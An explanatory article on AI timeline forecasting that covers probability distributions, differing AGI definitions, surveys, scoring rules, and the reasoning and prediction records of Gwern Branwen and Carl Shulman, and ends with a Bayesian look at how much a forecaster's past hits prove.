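# Consulting experts on AI timelines

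## What does an AI timeline forecast say, and who can be asked for one?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined AI capability first exists. The capability people ask about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Investors, laboratory managers and officials who write AI policy want such forecasts. No measurement can settle the date, so they rely on other people's judgment. They may read a survey of researchers, look up a forecasting website, or turn to one of a few individuals known for following the subject closely over a long period, such as the essayist Gwern Branwen and the researcher Carl Shulman.

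### Dates and distributions

A forecaster who says AGI will arrive in 2035 might be nearly sure of the mid-2030s, or might not be surprised by either 2028 or 2070. A forecast is more informative if it gives probabilities for several dates. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2060. Here 2035 is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The forecaster puts another 40% of the probability on 2036 through 2060, and the last 10% on later dates or never.

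In this forecast, the seven years from 2029 to 2035 have 40 points of probability, or nearly 6 a year, while the next twenty-five years have the same 40 points, or 1.6 a year. The single most likely year (the mode) therefore very probably falls before the median. If 2028 ends without AGI, the forecaster should drop the 10% that has expired and rescale the rest. The chance of AGI by 2035 becomes 40/90, or 44%, so the median moves past 2035 just because time has passed. A safety team that needs its safeguards working before AGI exists should care mostly about the 10% chance of AGI by 2028, which a median of 2035 alone doesn't show.

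In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress in 2027. Several newspapers later reported that the group had moved its prediction later. In reply, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explained that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year, and that the newspapers had compared it with medians or with the output of a newer model. The forecasts had moved later, as the newspapers reported, but the medians had not started at 2027. Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

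Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave his forecast as a distribution in *AI Timelines* in 2021. He put the probability of "transformative AI", by which he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers arrival after 2100 or never. Lifland held roughly the same view in 2021, but by 2025 his median had moved three decades earlier, so it helps to know when a forecast was made.

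### Which event?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel of AI experts two questions about AI timelines. The first was about a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a software task an AI system can finish at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. The median expert expected a system to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The second question was about when AGI would arrive, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050.

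In that question, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date of 2050 is conditional on most panelists agreeing, some time before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Someone who holds both figures therefore puts 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% on AGI by 2050. The conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065, or 60% overall, so this person's unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065.

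Forecasters often place a milestone called the Automated Coder between a benchmark score and AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than AI coding. Because this definition depends on what a company would choose, a test score cannot establish that the milestone has been reached. Some people think AGI would follow soon after. In April 2025, for example, Lifland forecast a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", for 2030 and AGI one year later.

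Large surveys of researchers use another event, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In late 2023 the researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

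The definition has stayed the same since the first survey in the series, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), so changes in the forecasts reflect changes in opinion, or at least in who answers. The 50% year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the 2022 survey. It later fell to 2047, and then to 2042 in answers that the research group AI Impacts collected in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

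HLMI looks harder to achieve than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because HLMI covers every task, apparently including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers forecast an earlier date for HLMI than the panel does for AGI. This may be partly because HLMI need only be feasible, whereas the panel's AGI must be on sale and most panelists must agree that it has arrived. The two groups also have different members, and question wording can move survey answers by decades. Even so, a harder event may not always get a later forecast date.

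Small changes in a threshold also matter. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The median respondent saw an even chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for. Raising the threshold to 99% of tasks doubled the time to 50 years.

Some people define AGI loosely enough to think it is already here. In September 2026, Insider.gr carried a Bloomberg article reporting that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted that the company's Astra model might open the AGI era. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers by the trade publication Cybernews, in which 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought it could never be built. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that readers learn very little from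 the word "AGI" in a forecast until the forecaster defines it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, distinguishes between when a capability exists in a laboratory, when firms deploy it widely, and when it affects the economy. Each stage can come well before the next, so a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

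### Keeping score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten events is well calibrated if seven of them occur. This is a fairly low standard, because anyone who knows that about seven in ten such events happen could meet it without knowing anything about the particular cases.

Tournament organisers therefore often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster above scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each of the seven events that occurred and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven that occurred and 20% to the other three would average 0.019. One who declared all ten events certain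 would average 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Scores for the invented AGI forecast can't be averaged over ten cases, because on any one definition AGI arrives only once. If 2028 ends without it, the forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01, much better than the 0.25 of a colleague who said 50%. But the outcome favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.8 to 1, because the first thought it 90% likely and the second thought it 50% likely. A single coin toss landing heads is slightly stronger evidence, at 2 to 1, that the coin has two heads rather than being fair. The outcome also barely tests the rest of the forecast, including the probabilities for 2035 and 2060.

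The published forecasts have not been tested yet either. The 2023 researchers' curve gives a 10% probability by the end of 2027, when it can first be checked. Its main test comes two decades later. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's chief weaknesses and point out that experts cannot yet have a track record on AGI itself.

People can score only forecasts of nearer milestones. In 2022 the surveyed researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but systems could do it by 2024 at the latest. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers of experts, the public and proven generalist forecasters were all between 3 and 4 hours. METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Results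 like these distinguish more accurate forecasters from less accurate ones, but nobody has yet been able to check whether skill on these questions carries over to a question about AGI.

### Who is available

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is the most convenient guide to who can be asked for a forecast. According to the review, there are no experts who can say when AGI will come, only groups with different weaknesses. It covers five such groups. Two consist of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Another is the community on Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' forecasts.

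| Group, and date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | What counts as AGI | Weaknesses, according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | No clear definition | Selection for optimism; incentive to hype |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | HLMI | No forecasting expertise; some answers inconsistent or already wrong |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | 2029 | A four-part test that includes robotics | Seemingly people with an unusual interest in AI |
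| 33 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2047 or 2048 | The same four-part test | Little knowledge of AI; forecasts predate ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, a superforecasting team, 2023 | about 2029 | The same four-part test | Selection for interest in AI |

Most entries in the middle column can't be compared directly because the rows differ in event and date. Only the last three rows share a definition. Among those, the forecasts from two groups of superforecasters differ by nearly twenty years. It is unclear from the review how much of that gap comes from ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts and how much from Samotsvety's deeper engagement with AI. The company leaders' forecast of 2026 can't be scored, even though that year has arrived, because there is no agreed definition of what they predicted.

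80,000 Hours doesn't dismiss the leaders, though. They and their staff see the next generation of systems before anyone else does, and their predictions of recent progress have been among the most accurate, if too optimistic. Published researchers are a broader group with less at stake, but Portfolio reports that 10% of the 19,874 people invited to the newest survey of them replied. It adds that staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

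Public forecasting platforms react to news much faster than an annual survey can, but their questions have to be narrow so that somebody can eventually resolve them. 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus test is too strict because it includes general robotic skills, but also too lax because a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Two further sources, independent writers and public models, fall outside the five groups. Much of the influential work on timelines appears in blogs and forums, and Sarma and colleagues count the people who produce it among the deepest thinkers on the question. Branwen and Shulman are two of these independent writers. A public model is a published calculation that derives a timeline from stated assumptions. Readers can inspect and change those assumptions, which they can't do with an executive's hunch. The best-known model is Ajeya Cotra's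 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated when the computing power to match the human brain would become available and put the median around 2050. However, modest changes to a model's inputs can move the result by decades, and choosing the inputs takes judgement. Lifland, who helped build one of these models, places his own median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's output.

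### Two kinds of expertise

Most of these weaknesses arise because knowledge of AI and practice at forecasting do not always go together. Karnofsky argues that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will come, because the question draws on neuroscience, economics and history as well as computing. He compares relying on AI researchers alone to relying on solar-energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change. Grace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own survey, whose respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill. The superforecasters of 2022, meanwhile, made predictions about growth in the computing power used for training, and these have already proved wrong.

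The obvious remedy is to ask people with both kinds of skill, and there are a few, such as the group Samotsvety, which Lifland has helped lead. But people rarely study AI timelines at length unless they already suspect that AI will matter soon, so their early dates may reflect who chose to study the question as much as what they learned. Lifland used to correct for this. In 2021 he kept his median at 2060, partly because of a rule of thumb that people in AI and AI safety lean towards short timelines. The next year, after he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, he brought it forward to about 2050.

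## What did Gwern Branwen and Carl Shulman predict, and how did they reason?

Lifland's old rule of thumb would have led him to discount both Branwen and Shulman. Each took an interest in AI in the 2000s, among people who already expected it to change the world. But at first Branwen expected AGI well after 2050, and Shulman expected it around the middle of the century. Both later moved their dates much earlier, mainly because developers kept getting better systems by training AI with more computing power.

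### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American essayist who learned to write by editing Wikipedia and publishes on his website, Gwern.net. His reputation as an AI forecaster comes mainly from his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote it just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Its design was old and simple, yet people could teach it a new task by typing a few examples into the prompt, an ability nobody had built into it.

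According to the scaling hypothesis, simple networks with simple learning rules become more intelligent as developers make them larger and train them on more, and more varied, data, and this is enough to reach AGI. Many researchers in 2020 thought that AI needed cleverer algorithms, and that making networks larger would soon bring smaller improvements.

Branwen uses arithmetic to explain why larger networks might develop understanding as well as better memory. A network can predict the answers to sums in its training text by storing every sum or by representing a procedure for addition. Storage is easier at first, and a small network with little data never does more than this. But the internet contains far too many sums to store. Past some point the procedure becomes the easier way to predict the text, so training favours it. Branwen thinks that training on thousands of kinds of task similarly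 favours a general procedure for learning new ones. He offered this as his best guess on a question that researchers had not settled.

Branwen's main evidence was a finding by OpenAI's researchers that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in the computation used to train it, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same percentage. GPT-3 followed this trend. However, nobody can tell from the curve which abilities will appear at a given level of error. Branwen raised this problem himself and had no answer to it, so his hypothesis predicts the direction of progress but not its timing.

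The essay's own forecasts are mostly about model size. Branwen thought that models with trillions of parameters would be feasible and useful, on training budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million, and that models would beat many benchmarks by the time they reached ten trillion parameters. He relied for dates on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated decades earlier that computers would support insect-level systems in the 2010s and the first sub-human ones in the 2020s. Branwen said Moravec's forecasts were holding up. He said only that the decade ahead should be interesting.

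He also predicted, wrongly, that few organisations would change their research because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race, since he thought the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular. By May 2022 he was reporting that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scale.

### How Branwen changed his mind

Branwen wrote the essay after seeing GPT-3, and he admits that the results surprised him. Other large language models had led him to think that the gains from scaling were starting to shrink, and that by about 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. He didn't predict GPT-3, but he recognised its importance early, when many people discussing it were complaining that it hadn't even set new records on standard tests.

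Branwen described how he reached his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2024, in a conversation he has republished as *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. In the mid-2000s he read Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argued that once enough computing power was available, somebody would find the algorithm to match the human brain. Branwen thought this was magical thinking, because algorithms were difficult mathematics and buying a faster computer wouldn't supply the insight.

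Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, took the argument more seriously and published updated extrapolations on his blog. As Branwen recalls them, Legg expected the first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents with general abilities around 2025, and AGI by 2030. Some web pages credit these dates to Branwen, who was very sceptical of the argument behind them at the time. The first date looks accurate if GPT-2, released in 2019, counts as a generalist system, but Branwen doesn't specify what would count as one in his paraphrase.

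Branwen first had doubts in the early 2010s, when DanNet and AlexNet, two image-recognition networks that ran on graphics chips (GPUs), did strikingly well. He wondered whether they were an isolated success or the start of what Moravec had described. Over the following years he kept reading new papers and saw researchers go from one GPU to two and then to eight, while the datasets grew and the networks handled more kinds of problem. He remembers changing his mind gradually, as a steady trickle of results fitted Moravec's picture better than his own.

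GPT-3 was a good test of how much scale matters. The increase in scale from GPT-2 was one of the largest in the history of neural networks, and it applied to language in general, whereas earlier successes had often come in a single game. GPT-3 should have been far better than GPT-2 with hardly any new ideas if scale mattered, and unimpressive if it didn't matter much. Branwen says he was convinced by a chart in the first pages of the GPT-3 paper that showed the model learning from a few examples.

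Branwen gives two reasons why other people missed it. First, they hadn't followed the earlier results. In 2017, for example, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published scaling laws that seemed to continue almost indefinitely, but the work had no immediate use and most people forgot it. Second, they overrated algorithms, as he once had. He blames this on scientific papers, which present a discovery as the product of insight and leave out the trial and error that takes a great deal of computing power. Researchers who got a result by luck therefore assume that others got theirs by thinking. He adds that a version of residual networks, a design that transformed the field in 2015, had appeared in 1988, when nobody had the computers to show what it could do.

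This explanation is plausible, but Branwen gave it in hindsight, after he turned out to be right. Anyone who reads neglected papers for a decade will also find many that deserved neglect, and he doesn't say how often one of those impressed him.

He was harsher about professional researchers in 2020, when he wrote that they had no coherent model of AI progress and learned nothing from failed predictions. Surveys of researchers give his criticism some support. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance had hardly moved by 2022, two years after GPT-3, and moved much earlier only in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT had made the progress obvious.

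### Branwen's dates

Branwen told Patel that after AlexNet his expected date for AGI dropped by about two years every year. If that means the date itself moved two years earlier each year, twelve years of this would move a forecast from the early 2050s to the late 2020s. He published no yearly figures to check this against. The steady drift also suggests that he was reacting too little to each new result, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year already has a reason to choose it now.

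On a few occasions Branwen thought he had updated his views too far, including after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is rewarded for good results. Branwen thinks people read too much into the victory. Large projects of the same kind later struggled with hard problems outside simulated games, and he began to suspect that he had overshot as well. The GPT models then restored his confidence, because developers could train a network on text first and add a little reinforcement learning at the end. He still believed in scale in general, but for a time he had expected it to benefit the wrong method.

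The one AGI date Branwen gave in the interview is 2028, which he called "the Anthropic timeline". He said it was a good starting point for personal planning. If AGI is a few years away, he can write a project proposal now and leave the work to an AI. If AGI doesn't come, he has lost little, since he would have finished few projects in that time and can still do them himself. A person could sensibly plan this way while giving AGI by 2028 a probability well below 50%. Branwen stated no probability and didn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score him on 2028.

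He has made more specific forecasts about technology. In May 2022 he made predictions for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and he later added bracketed comments on how they turned out.

| What Branwen expected in May 2022 | His later comment |
|---|---|
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | His most important wrong prediction |
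| Neural networks would overtake older methods on data in tables | Largely true |
| Somebody would get around to generating music "at some point" | The companies Suno and Udio did, and were sued |
| The largest vision models would resist images designed to fool them | Not yet proven; researchers dropped the subject |
| Models would learn continually while in use | Research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice yet |
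| A successor to DeepMind's general-purpose agent Gato "may or may not" generalise remarkably well | Unknown; Google moved DeepMind on to language models |
| At least one development would take everyone by surprise | Probably ChatGPT |

None of these forecasts has a probability, and Branwen graded them himself. The forecast about Gato could not have been wrong. The one about music had no deadline except the essay's general two-year horizon. He left some clearer predictions ungraded, including one that self-driving cars would make no major progress. He also predicted that developers would stop adding parameters and train models of existing size on more data, because DeepMind had shown that the largest models were trained on too little. That made his 2020 forecasts, which were stated in parameters, a poor guide, even though the general claim about scale had held up.

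Branwen says he doesn't feel bad about the failed prediction, since nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. That is fair about the launch, but he had predicted that the large companies would hold back, and two years earlier that few organisations would take up scaling at all. Both times he understood what larger models could do but underestimated how quickly companies would act on it. This matters for timelines because the companies decide how much computing power to buy. Someone who accepted what Branwen said about the technology in 2020, and also his view of the companies, would have expected slower progress than actually occurred.

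### Shulman's argument from evolution and computing power

Carl Shulman studied philosophy at Harvard and law at New York University. According to the AI Prophecy Index's *Carl Shulman*, an unofficial profile, he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and from 2012 to 2024 a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He rarely speaks in public. His fullest account of his timelines is in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), the first half of an eight-hour conversation. It was his second podcast. Many of Patel's earlier guests had told Patel that they got a lot of their biggest ideas from Shulman.

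Shulman argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do so with no more computation than evolution used, and probably far less. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this argument in a 2012 paper, *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* One difficulty is that people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on one planet in a trillion, so their existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily.

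In 2023 Shulman told Patel that he didn't think it mattered much whether evolution had needed a rare accident to produce intelligence. He noted that octopuses are also quite sophisticated and evolved their brains separately. If the accident was the origin of cells or of brains, engineers can skip it. Patel replied that octopuses never reached human intelligence, which might mean that the hard step came later. Shulman cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted neurons in many species and found that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. People have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and spend longer growing up, which Shulman compares to training a larger model for longer.

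He had been more hesitant in 2021, when he said the evidence leaned towards this view but didn't establish it. Among living people, brain volume correlates with measured cognitive ability at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and it accounts for a minority of the genetic influence. To explain the rest, Shulman suggested differences in attention, motivation and the length of childhood, along with harmful mutations.

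Evolution gives Shulman an upper limit on the computation AGI could need. For a lower limit, he thinks it very unlikely that AGI could run on a tiny fraction of an insect's brain power. He says that in the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly over each tenfold increase in computation between the limits. Suppose the limits were 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ operations. A developer who went from 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ would cover five of the ten tenfold increases, and so have a 50% chance of reaching AGI.

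On this reasoning, the date depends on how fast developers move through the range. Shulman cites Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI, for the estimate that the computation used in machine-learning systems had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since the early 1950s. A little over half of that growth happened before 2010 and the rest in the thirteen years or so after, so developers had been covering the range about four times as fast since 2010 as before.

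Companies couldn't keep increasing their spending at that pace for long. Patel guessed that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to $100 million to train, within the budget Branwen had named in 2020. Shulman was certain that companies would spend $1 billion on a training run, and he thought they could reach $100 billion by using existing chip factories to make AI chips. Reaching $1 trillion would require many new factories. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, and at 2% a year, growing tenfold takes about 116 years.

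Shulman concluded that his probability for advanced AI was concentrated in the next ten years, compared with the rest of the century. He expected the current surge to cover about half the remaining range in ten years "and some". If the probability is spread evenly over that range, and AGI arrives at some point, there is about a 50% chance that it arrives in that time. He thought recent progress in language models supported this. This was the closest he came to giving a timeline in the interview, and he named no median year. He was talking about AI that could drive an intelligence explosion, even if it didn't match people at everything.

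The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the range in the example ran to 10⁴⁵ operations, the same five steps would cover a quarter of it and the chance would fall to 25%. A critic could also reject the even spread, since biology gives no reason to think each factor of ten is equally likely. The argument is most useful for explaining why the chance per year should be unusually high while computation is growing so fast. That holds for most ways of spreading the probability, though the size of the chance varies greatly. Cotra's biological anchors report put similar reasoning into a model that other people could inspect.

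### When AI does the research

Shulman's second argument is about what happens once AI can help improve AI. He made an early version of it at MIRI about ten years before the interview, using data from Intel and other chipmakers. In 2023 he used figures from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by a group of economists. Over the period it covers, the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the research effort needed to keep up that progress rose 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of computing power per dollar and a little over four of research effort, so each doubling of effort came with between four and five doublings of computing power per dollar.

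If AI systems do the research, doubling the computing power also doubles the number of researchers. Each improvement takes more researchers than the last, which is why people often read these figures as showing diminishing returns, but the extra difficulty uses up only a small part of the doubling. The rest makes the next improvement come sooner.

Shulman expects software to lead, since a better algorithm works at once on every chip a company already owns. He estimated that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25% to 35% more effort than the one before, and he put the 2023 doubling time at eight months. If AI did all the work, and the effort rose by 30% each time, the next doubling would take 8 × 1.3 ÷ 2 = 5.2 months and the one after that 3.4 months. The acceleration would continue until software came close to the best that the hardware allowed.

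Shulman thinks this process would matter well before AI could do everything a person can. Making researchers 50% or 100% more productive would be enough. Patel objected that a few exceptional people make most of the breakthroughs, citing Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. If AI can't do their part of the job, automating the rest may not help much. Shulman saw a lot of truth in this. The stronger such bottlenecks are, he said, the more of the gains will come only once AI can do the whole job. He also thought AI could contribute things no laboratory would hire people for, such as writing a billion programming exercises to train the next model.

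The disagreement is about how far research can be divided into parts. It affects the date of AGI because, if bottlenecks are weak, partly capable AI makes fully capable AI arrive sooner. It has an even larger effect on what happens after AGI. Shulman said in 2021 that he expected broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year.

### Shulman's bets

Shulman bet that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol, and won. He had looked at the past progress of Go programs and at how much more DeepMind was spending than earlier developers. He also extrapolated from the version that had beaten a weaker professional, Fan Hui, and considered what DeepMind must have believed to arrange the match.

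He reported the bet in an online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher known for warning that AI will probably kill everyone. MIRI published the transcript, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, on 4 December 2021. In it Shulman also mentioned losing an even-odds bet on how well the United States would control the pandemic, and winning another that vaccines would be approved and deployed faster than ever before. A reader objected that the 1957 flu vaccine had taken about five months, compared with about eleven for the COVID-19 vaccine, so whether Shulman should have won the second bet may depend on its wording.

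Most of the discussion was about whether trends in AI can be trusted. Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster who always expects a trend to continue will have many small successes and then a large failure when it breaks. His example was processor clock speed, which was still rising impressively each year in 2000 but didn't keep up that pace. People later redrew their graphs with other measures so that progress still looked steady. Shulman agreed that trends break and expected more breaks further into the future. Scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, which made him "pretty confident of the next couple" but not of the next ten.

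Shulman and Yudkowsky differed over GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if it improved on benchmarks in line with the graphs but still seemed little smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep improving along with the scores. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and most people who used both models found it much smarter. This is only slight evidence in Shulman's favour, because Yudkowsky had called the other outcome possible rather than likely. Shulman also predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would profit from them. Use has grown enormously, but it's harder to judge whether buyers have profited.

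In the second half of the 2023 interview, Shulman told Patel that in the 2010s he and others had worked out which companies would gain most if his picture of AI was right. They picked companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. Shulman said these picks had done better than the market, though he gave no figures. He accepted that his view contradicted the theory that market prices already reflect what is known, and said investors were still catching up. The picks' success is evidence that he foresaw the AI boom, but much weaker evidence about AGI, because the same shares would have done well if AI had become a large industry and then stopped improving.

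The clearest probability Shulman gave Patel was for a forcible takeover by AI, which he put at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%. The number rose partly because he had hoped for 40 or 50 years to prepare, and by 2023 no longer expected to get them. By his own account, his early view of how AI would develop held up better than his early estimate of when it would arrive.

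### Advice without a public record

Shulman has had much of his influence as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. When Yudkowsky asked in 2021 how independently its staff had reached their opinions, Cotra, who worked there, joked that few of those opinions were independent of Shulman, "the source of all opinions". Shulman answered more modestly that he had worked out the argument about brains and evolution by himself long before, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had heard it from him but had also arrived at parts of it independently. Shulman also advised on a report by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, about how AI could speed up its own development. The report grew out of Shulman's earlier work.

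Anyone who consults several people from this circle may therefore hear one person's argument more than once. The arrangement also makes Shulman hard to assess. He told Patel that he had a backlog of unpublished ideas. He tries to turn every vague consideration into a rough calculation, and for one project he went through the major scientific fields and the industries in the US economic statistics to look for possible global catastrophes. A client may find this very useful, but when the results go into private advice, outsiders can't tell when he first made a prediction or how many of his predictions turned out wrong.

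Public records of Shulman's predictions are sparse. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Carl Shulman*, a page meant to preserve his important public predictions, listed two questions. His two interviews with 80,000 Hours that summer were mainly about the economy, government and society after AGI. His profile on the AI Prophecy Index counts 22 claims and marks 5 as confirmed, 5 as unfolding and 12 as early. These totals don't show how accurate he has been, because the profile omits the wording of the claims and the reasons for the grades, and the index has no category for failed predictions.

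## How much does one person's record of predictions prove?

People remember that a forecaster predicted something correctly, but few know how many other predictions that person made. Shulman's profile on the AI Prophecy Index is an extreme case, because it has no category for failed predictions. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much this missing information matters.

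### What a hit is worth

Suppose that 10% of commentators on AI are skilled at predicting it, and that striking predictions come true 50% of the time for skilled commentators and 5% of the time for unskilled ones. If 1,000 commentators each make one such prediction, 50 of the 100 skilled ones will be right, and so will 45 of the 900 unskilled ones. One success therefore raises the chance that a commentator is skilled from 10% to 53% (50 out of 95), but somebody who picks one of these 95 people to consult will still pick an unskilled one who got lucky nearly half the time.

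Now suppose the 95 each make a second prediction of the same kind. About 68 of them get it wrong, and 25 of those are skilled, so the chance that any one of them is skilled falls to 37%. For those who get it right, the chance rises to 92%. In this example, a correct prediction multiplies the odds of skill by ten and a wrong one roughly halves them, so it takes three or four wrong predictions to cancel out a correct one.

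A reader who doesn't count the misses can therefore badly misjudge a commentator's skill. If the commentator has made ten predictions and the reader hears only that at least one came true, the chance that the commentator is skilled is 22%, because 40% of unskilled commentators would get at least one of ten right. If the reader then learns that the other nine failed, the chance drops to 0.3%.

Vague wording also makes a successful prediction weaker evidence of skill. Someone who predicts that AI will "transform" an industry can claim success under many outcomes. If unskilled commentators could claim a hit 25% of the time instead of 5%, one hit would raise the chance that a commentator is skilled to only 18%.

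The 92% after two hits also assumes that the second was independent of the first. Someone who decided in 2015 that larger networks would keep getting better could have predicted useful chatbots, heavy demand for Nvidia's chips and AI that writes software. Those three hits would come mostly from one belief. If the first hit guaranteed the second, the chance that the forecaster is skilled stays at 53%. Shulman's choice of shares and his expectations for GPT-4 overlap in this way, and so do many of Branwen's successes.

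Most people look into a commentator's record only after a successful prediction has made them well known. Admirers then go through the commentator's old writings and find more correct predictions. Nobody does the same for commentators who stayed obscure, so it is hard to say how many of them wrote equally promising things. Striking predictions about AI can also take years to come true or fail, so even a careful reader may have only a handful to judge by.

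### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo has an unusually long list of early predictions. In 2021, four years before *AI 2027*, he published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which imagined AI's progress year by year from 2022 to 2026. He tried to make it as realistic as he could, though he offered it as one way things might go. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), one reader graded its predictions for the first three years.

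The grader, whom a commenter calls Jonny, listed everything in those years that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction. Some were precise, but others were not, such as "In 2022, the hype is building". The grader gave each prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. The grader also rated each one's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to go on. This took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches.

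| Year | Predictions graded | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The post's total line doesn't match its rows. It counts 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, which leaves out two of the 35. Its average correctness score, 1.43 out of 2, is also slightly higher than the 1.34 calculated from the rows.

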